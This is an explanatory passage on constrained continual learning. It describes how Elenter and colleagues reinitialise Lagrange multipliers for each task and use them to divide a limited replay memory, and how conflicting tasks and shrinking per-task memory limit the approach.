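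Elenter and colleagues reinitialise all the multipliers for each task. A high multiplier means preserving performance on an old task makes the new one much harder to learn, so the right value depends on both tasks. They also use the multipliers to divide a limited memory of old examples among the tasks, giving more space to those that are harder to preserve.

The limits also have to allow for differences between the tasks. If no model does well on both an old task and a new one, raising the multiplier can satisfy the constraint only by reducing performance on the new task. With several old tasks, there may be no model that satisfies all the constraints.

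The limited memory also leaves fewer samples for each task as the number of tasks grows. If it holds 1,000 examples, a single earlier task can use all of them, but ten earlier tasks have only 100 each on average. Estimates of the error on each task are then about three times as noisy, which makes the multipliers that depend on them less reliable.
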